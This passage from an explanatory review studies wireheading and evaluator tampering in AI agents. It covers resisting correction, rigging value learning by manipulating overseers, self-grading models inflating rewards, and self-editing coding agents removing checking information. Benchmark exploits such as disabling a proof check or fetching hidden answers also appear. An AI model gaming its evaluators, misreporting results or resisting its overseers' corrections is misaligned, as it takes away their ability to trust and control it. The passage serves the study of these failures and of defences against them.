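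Dewey's proposal can be reconciled with the argument from present goals, which depends on the agent never using a future utility function. Hibbard points out that the proposal is equivalent to a single utility function, u′, that never changes. This function already contains the rule for learning from evidence. Dewey's agent can therefore judge every future by its present goal, as long as that goal is u′ and not its current mixture of possible goals.

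The hedonistic chess agent gains from a string that makes its evaluator return 1. Dewey's agent gains from such a string only if its rule treats the string as evidence that every outcome is good, which a sensible rule would not do. However, the agent can still affect h, and therefore the evidence the rule uses to work out the agent's goal.

### When the motive to tamper returns

In Armstrong's variant of the example, the agent still divides its values evenly between cake and death, but it now predicts that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is therefore worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question and causes three deaths. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would give up some utility to get someone to say that cake was right.

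The fault is in the agent's beliefs. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" should already believe that cake is right. It would then bake a cake whether or not it asked, and both options would be worth 1. Armstrong's general requirement, "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to any possible goal. The agent can still learn a lot from an answer it can't predict.

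*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent can steer it towards a goal on average. Its example is a child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend becoming a banker, which brings a reward of 10, and the father would recommend becoming a doctor, which brings 1, so the child asks the mother.

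Such an agent may even give up reward to rig the answer. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 2. The child expects 10 − 2 = 8 from asking her and 1 from asking the father, so it asks the mother. This leaves it worse off by either standard, with 8 instead of 10 under the banker's rewards and −1 instead of 1 under the doctor's.

Preventing the agent from changing the average is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The probability that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so if the agent wins 30% of its games, it can raise its success rate to nearly 100%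 by reversing its goal.

They therefore propose a stronger condition, that the process be "uninfluenceable". The right goal must depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. If the child knows that its parents agree, but not on what, asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled before the child asked. An agent that learns its goal this way has no reason to manipulate the process. Everitt and colleagues likewise favour placing the goal outside the agent's influence, but warn that such a goal is harder to specify and takes more computation to pursue.

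We can test a proposed value learner by imagining a button that rewrites the brains of the people who supply its goal. Suppose these people want a difficult project, which the agent has a 30% chance of completing. If it presses the button, they will ask for something trivial instead. An agent that takes their latest request as the truth about its goal expects a 100% chance of success if it presses the button and 30% if it doesn't, so it presses. An agent that ignores requests made after the rewriting expects a 30% chance either way.

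The button makes the manipulation obvious, but real influence comes in degrees. An agent might ask its question when people are tired, word it ambiguously, or choose whom to ask. Its learning rule would have to classify each of these as a way of producing an answer, while still letting the agent learn from ordinary conversation.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

Demski's 2017 essay distinguishes the easy problem of wireheading, which the argument from present goals solves, from the hard problem, which it leaves open. In the easy problem, designers have a utility function that the machine can run, so they can build planner B, which applies that function to each predicted future. In the hard problem, they cannot put the function in a module because it has to be learned from people.

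The distinction between using a function and mentioning it applies here too. If designers tell a machine to maximise "whatever these people want", the machine can change what that description refers to by changing the people. The designers would rather give it the wants themselves, but nobody knows how to write those down. Demski thinks Dewey's uncertainty over utility functions does not obviously solve the hard problem, because it is unclear how to set up the uncertainty correctly.

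Demski later divided the problem of faked observations similarly. In the easy case, the agent's world model includes the delusion box, so the agent knows the box does not change the world, and a utility function like Hibbard's is enough. In the hard case, the model has flaws that nobody has identified, and the agent may find a situation that the model gets wrong. Hibbard's agents face only the easy case, because each learns an essentially correct model of a world with three variables.

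One response to the hard problem is to treat people as the evaluator and have the agent choose actions they would approve of, rather than infer what they want. This gives designers something definite to consult, but the agent must still predict what people will approve of, and people can approve of a plan because it misleads them.

### Resistance to correction

Solving the easy problem has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Suppose the designers of the chess agent decide that it should teach beginners instead of winning. The corrected agent would often let its opponents win. If it scored only 0.1 a step by the original function, accepting the correction would be worth 1.5 and preventing it would be worth 6, just as with the evaluator that always returns 1.

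The same reasoning can make an agent stop learning its goal. If designers implement value learning by replacing the agent's utility function as evidence comes in, a realistic agent scores each replacement with its current function. It may then turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. For example, the cake agent refused to ask because asking scored 1 and not asking scored 1.5, and it could have secured the 1.5 permanently by deleting its ability to take instructions. An agent that maximises u′ has no such motive to stop learning, because learning is already part of its goal. But designers would have to get the learning rule right at the start, since the agent would resist changes to that rule too.

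Armstrong's alternative is to make the agent indifferent to a change of goal. When the agent switches from a utility function u to another, v, it receives a compensating constant, so that its score becomes

v − (the v it expects after the switch) + (the u it would have expected without the switch).

If the agent expected 10 units of u and will now expect 4 units of v, its new score is v − 4 + 10, which averages 10, so the switch doesn't change its expected score. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely for u before the switch and purely for v afterwards, and has no motive to block or encourage the change.

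Indifference has its own drawbacks. The agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. A robot that will become a gardener tomorrow would pave over the garden today if that helped slightly with today's task. The agent may also have no reason to maintain the mechanism that lets people change its goal, or to build that mechanism into machines it creates.

### Self-improvement and continued learning

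An agent might also become hard to correct without resisting anyone. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent should remain "teachable", meaning that it can still absorb corrections after any change it is allowed to make. They build on their 2025 paper, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, which found that changes can improve performance while undermining the conditions for learning. General guarantees that a learner will generalise from limited data require a fixed bound on the complexity of the models it can reach. An agent that keeps enlarging its models may treat each correction as an isolated exception and otherwise behave as before.

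Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent could lose teachability. It might simplify its model of the world until it can no longer represent a concept such as consent. It might reduce the weight its learning rule gives to human feedback. Or it might change how it decides on modifications, so that it rejects any that would make it easier to correct.

They suggest that agents will have an incentive to make such changes because corrections can lower expected utility. Whether a planner has this incentive depends on what it expects people to correct. For the chess agent, human feedback is a gamble, like the undocumented command. It might improve the agent's play, but people might also use it to change the agent's goal. To achieve its present goal, the agent should keep accepting feedback as long as people are unlikely enough to change that goal. It would do better still to accept only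 the advice about chess, if it could separate that from advice about its goal.

Wang and colleagues tested the loss of teachability in a small experiment. They compared a simple classifier whose training stopped at a fixed budget with one trained for more than twice as long. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When both received the same corrective training, accuracy on new examples of the correction rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. Both gains are tiny, and the difference between them is much smaller than their margins of error (0.39 and 0.33 points). The second classifier also did not choose to train for longer, so the experiment does not show that an agent would be motivated to do so. The result illustrates what Wang and colleagues have in mind, but is weak evidence that self-modifying agents will behave this way.

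They propose accepting a modification only if it preserves both performance and teachability. They recognise that an agent able to rewrite this test could remove it, so they suggest enforcing it from outside, for example in hardware. The test then needs the same physical protection as a fixed evaluator.

### Preserving concern for people as a network learns

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a working system. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer, has proposed giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child. Balogh asks whether one network can teach another to put people's welfare before its own reward, and whether this priority survives further learning.

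In the main simulated world, people become thirsty and need water within two steps. The trained network can bring water, replace poisoned water, or earn reward from a task of its own. Like Hibbard, Balogh defines the goal by the state of the world rather than by a report of it. The grade is 0 if somebody receives poisoned water, 0.2 if a request goes unanswered, and 1 if nobody comes to harm. A witness, which may be the teaching network or a sensor, makes people's states observable but does not determine what counts as harm.

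The network rates each action by the worst harm it might lead to, assuming the network makes the best available choices afterwards. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the network works on its own task first, it does no immediate harm but no longer has time to both replace the water and deliver it, so this action gets 0.2. Replacing the water gets 1. A veto then removes every action rated below 0.5, and the network chooses among the rest based on its own reward. If every action is rated below 0.5, only the highest-rated ones remain. Because the veto excludes actions instead of subtracting a penalty, no amount of reward can outweigh it.

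Further learning could still change the internal representation on which the ratings depend, much as a new world model can change the meaning of a belief state. Balogh's system therefore accepts an update only if it can still recover the required judgements from the new representation, with a safety margin. One experiment added a second world in which the network had to avoid saying harmful things. The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes overall.

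The design also limits what the network can gain by hiding evidence. When the network cannot predict what an action will lead to, it uses the worst case, so covering a sensor would not make a harmful action look acceptable. Balogh also tests the opposite rule, which treats an action as harmless until the network learns otherwise, and so could permit a harmful action whose effects are unknown.

False evidence is more dangerous than missing evidence, because when a witness falsely reports that a thirsty person is satisfied, the network has no uncertainty to make it cautious. Balogh includes trials with falsified witness reports to show how the system depends on its assumptions. The formal guarantee requires a correct model of each action's results, an exact description of each situation, and an update rule and veto that the network cannot tamper with. Hinton expects that a caring machine would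 not want to switch off its own care, but Balogh has no general result on whether the network would keep the mechanism if it could choose.

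## What experiments with learning systems show

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether judging futures by present goals stops a planner from tampering with its evaluator. Such a test would compare two otherwise identical planners that can alter their evaluators. One would score each future with the evaluator it has now, and the other with the evaluator it would have in that future. The second kind, the hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, remains a mathematical model. Existing experiments test related behaviour in simulated planners, agents that can set their own reward, and language models that rewrite the programs they run in.

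### Simulated planners

The simulations by Majha and colleagues are the closest in subject to this question. They gave small software approximations of AIXI access to some of their own internal parts and demonstrated the resulting opportunities for wireheading. But these agents seek to maximize reward received through a reward channel, so the simulations do not show what a planner would do if it used its present utility function to score futures in which its evaluator had been altered.

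*AIXIjs* (2017) describes software in which an agent on a grid of 100 squares typically samples 600 possible futures of six steps each before every move, then takes the action that led to the best results. One demonstration includes a tile that lets the agent overwrite its reward readings. This is input tampering, because the evaluator adds up the readings as before.

Some of the planners in *AIXIjs* are knowledge seekers, which do not use a reward signal. Two of them value observations they consider improbable. In one experiment, both stopped exploring to watch a source of random noise next to the starting square. Orseau had warned of similar behavior, in which a knowledge seeker might stare at a detuned television. A third planner, which values changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. None of the three could alter its evaluator, and the two that watched the noise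 did so because their utility functions assign it high value.

In one version, the third planner could learn only the location of a dispenser. Once it had found the dispenser, it valued every action at 0 and wandered at random, because the software breaks ties randomly. A planner whose evaluator returned 1 for every history would also value every action equally. This supports the assumption that the chess agent would play carelessly after its evaluator was replaced with one of this kind.

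Everitt and Hutter came closest to a side-by-side comparison. Their two agents each chose one of 20 states, which combined five situations in the world with four settings of the reward sensor: accurate, inverted, always −3 and always 3. The agent that maximised the reward reading always chose the setting that shows 3. The other agent treated the reading as evidence about an unknown utility function and could take only actions that would not skew this evidence. In most versions of the experiment, this rule limited it to states with an accurate sensor.

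The restriction is essential, as a worked example in the same paper shows. A chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the restriction, the agent could lose on purpose and set its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only the less likely utility function fits that reading, so the agent would become certain that losing is good and score the plan at 1. With the restriction, losing is worth

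2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unrestricted version is no better than an ordinary reward maximiser at avoiding wireheading. Their experiment therefore shows that the restriction works in a small model. It does not show that the agent would turn down a flattering delusion if it were free to choose one. Both agents also had a reward channel, and neither could alter its evaluator.

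### Learners that can set their own reward

Developers increasingly use language models to grade their own work during training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting tested what happens when such a grade becomes the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

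- **Control:** the reward was the true score, and the model did not grade itself.
- **Honest:** the model graded itself, but the reward was still the true score.
- **Self-grade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that was present even when the grade did not set the reward, and linking the two added roughly 0.37.

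The effect was smaller on tasks with clear answers. In the self-grade condition, the gap on film reviews was about 0.20. In the honest condition, grades for reviews and arithmetic showed little or no inflation. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn a task and inflate its grades at the same time.

The model in the self-grade condition is its own evaluator, and training changed it until it gave almost everything full marks. But this change did not require the model to plan. As in Turner's account of training, reward would strengthen the habit of giving high grades even if the model never predicted that high grades would lead to reward.

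#### Agents that can reset their own needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave small agents an internal reward modelled on biological needs. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple grid world. They had three needs: to see new things, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time until the agent relieves it. The agent's "drive" is the sum of the squares of its needs, and its internal reward at each step is the fall in its drive:

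reward = drive before the step − drive after the step.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the intermediate values cancel. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 in internal reward, however often it relieves its needs. Reaching the goal brings a separate reward of up to 1.

Metoyer then added an action that sets all three needs to zero. This is also input tampering, because the reward formula stays the same. The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the number fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

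The agents used the reset action more than five times per episode in all 80 runs of the first task that included it, but this is a poor measure of tampering because an agent acting at random would use it about 91 times in a 640-step episode. The trained agents used it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the configuration, compared with 14% for random behaviour. Their overall behaviour was also close to random. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, which is different from learning to tamper.

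Unlike the trained agents, a perfect planner under this reward would have tampered and still completed the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task, and in every one, at least one path with one or two resets reached the goal and earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, probably because resets kept their needs near zero, so picking up the key or opening the door gave them almost no reward to learn from.

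In one configuration, the internal reward raised successful runs from 11 of 20 to all 20, but adding the reset action cut them to 1 of 20. Penalizing each reset restored learning, with 3 of 20 runs succeeding at a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 at 0.1. In an exact calculation for a smaller grid, the best plan reaches the goal whatever the penalty, and it stops using resets at a penalty of about 0.011.

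A follow-up study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), tested whether an automated search would find an internal reward that resists this failure. The search adjusted 12 numbers that determine how much the agent values four kinds of event, how far each event relieves a need, and how fast the needs return. This search and a random search used for comparison took 1,560 training runs in total. With the selected reward, all 20 new runs succeeded on the key-and-door task, but only 4 of 20 succeeded when Metoyer added a free reset action.

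Metoyer had publicly registered this prediction before running the test. The average success rate across training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved in separate runs without an internal reward. Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, again less often than they would have by acting at random. The search had never included the reset action, so it could not have rejected rewards vulnerable to the reset.

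In both of Metoyer's studies, the agents had a reward channel and were trained without a world model. They could not foresee what a reset would do before choosing it, so the results are about learning from reward, not about planning.

### Systems that edit their own code

Some recent systems come closer to a planner without a reward channel. They use a language model whose weights stay fixed, so no reward trains it while the system runs. The model rewrites the surrounding program, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory, and a search keeps the versions that score well on a test. The score still affects the system through this selection and through whatever the model reads about its results.

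In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a system as a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Their system tests each rewrite of its code on programming tasks instead of requiring proof that the rewrite is useful. It picks a coding agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on one benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%.

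Zhang and colleagues also used the system to tackle a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With long inputs, the model sometimes made up results from tools it had not run. The researchers scored each new version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. One version legitimately reached 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by removing information that the check needed to detect invented results, which left the fault unfixed and violated an instruction to leave that information alone.

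The check had not changed, so this was tampering with the evaluator's inputs. It is unclear whether the model meant to defeat the check. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from it, and the rewrite could have been a careless attempt to tidy the logs, with the high score an accident. But they found that versions gamed the score more often when the checking code was visible, which suggests that the model sometimes used what it knew about the check. They give no rates for this comparison.

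#### How often edits compromise the tests

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such edits in the published records of five systems. "Harness" is their word for the program around the model, and "tampering" covers any edit that compromises how the system runs, tests and selects its versions. They classify each case by the affected code's job, which may be running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results, or passing information to later rounds. They also classify it by the requirement it breaks. For example, a score may no longer measure what it should, a record may not match what happened, or part of a test may be missing.

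To find a reliable auditor, Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into real code changes. Each pair had one harmful edit and one harmless edit with the same apparent purpose. They then tested eight language models on telling the two apart. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an accuracy of 90.4%. For the full audit they chose the much cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna, which found 74.9% of the harmful edits when it had to search for them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It flagged problems in all five systems:

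| System | Rounds with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per round | Where they were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running versions (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording results (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running versions (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

Not all of these systems edit themselves. ADAS uses a fixed designer to write new agents, and ScientistOne's agents change the workspace where they do research tasks.

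Selection did not reliably remove the flagged edits. The best final agents contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of these edits had entered in the first ten rounds and were still there 80 to 100 rounds later.

The rates are high, but they don't measure deliberate cheating, because Wang and colleagues' definitions ignore both the model's intent and whether the edit helped the new version. False alarms could also inflate the figures. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the auditor had a 6.3% chance of flagging each, it would flag at least one in about 48% of such rounds. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering more closely than most ordinary edits would. The auditor also missed about a quarter of the harmful edits in the test, which lowers the figures.

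### Keeping the judge out of reach

Engineers still rely on Lenat's remedy for Eurisko, which is to keep the scoring code out of the program's reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the process that maintains its archive and selects agents from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such separation would help on three public benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 for people to examine in detail, and 69% of these contained at least one attempt to game the score. The selection includes attempts that people had deliberately elicited, so this figure does not estimate how often agents try to game the score. The first attempt typically came about 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done some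 legitimate work.

Zheng and colleagues then asked which of the recorded exploits would still have been possible under six protective measures. The most effective measure was to run the judge in a separate environment and pass it only the work the agent was supposed to submit. This would have blocked the known exploits in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks in each of four categories: seeing hidden information, changing trusted files, passing unauthorised material to the judge, and supplying the reward from an untrusted source.

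None of the six measures helped when the judge accepted work after an error in its own checks, or when its standard of success was too weak. In one mathematical task, the judge ran separately, but the submitted work contained a setting that switched off part of the proof check. The judge applied the setting and awarded full marks. In another task, the agent downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the correct format. Zheng and colleagues therefore also record what happens during each run. Their system reached a verdict on 52 of 60 runs that replayed known exploits, and correctly identified 50 of those 52. It certified none of the 60 as valid.

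A robot's success is harder to evaluate reliably than a program's. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can often be judged by running tests, while a robot's success has to be judged by sensors, people or learned detectors. A detector that checks whether a robot has grasped an object can miss a failure that its sensors don't register. The robot may then learn from the wrong result and repeat its error, and restoring its old software will not repair anything it has broken. The paper also says that a robot may need to improve how it evaluates its own attempts. Preventing any change to the evaluation method would stop tampering, but would also preserve the method's mistakes.

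### Telling motive from selection

A system can end up with a compromised evaluator even if no part of it had an incentive to compromise one. Suppose a program makes 100 random edits to its own code, and each has a 2% chance of breaking a test so that it reports a perfect score. The chance that at least one edit does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A search that keeps the version with the highest score will then keep a version with a broken test. Random variation and selection can therefore produce what looks like a deliberate attack on the test.

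To establish a motive, researchers have to show that a system chose to tamper because of what it expected tampering to achieve. Africa and Ting's comparison shows that linking the grade to the reward caused additional inflation, but the link worked through training, so the comparison does not show whether the models anticipated the reward. Metoyer's experiment has the same limitation. Agents trained with a larger penalty on resets used fewer of them, but they had two million steps to learn this by trial and error.

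Systems that edit their own code could provide better evidence, because a language model can read and reason about a test before making an edit. Researchers could give the same model the same code and vary only what it believes about the test, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. Compromising the test more often when the model expected this to raise its score would be evidence of a motive. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of hidden and visible checks is a step toward such an experiment. But even a clear result would leave open which goal the motive served, as it did in Højmark and colleagues' study.

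There is no such doubt about a simulated planner's motive, because its designers write the scoring rule. A direct test could use two planners with the same world model and search, and let both rewrite their evaluators. With a perfect world model and a complete search, the outcome would follow from the arithmetic of the chess example, and the experiment would only confirm that the code worked. A more informative test would use a learned world model and a limited search, and measure how often the planner that uses its present evaluator still tampers, either by mistake or because its evaluator looks only a few steps ahead.
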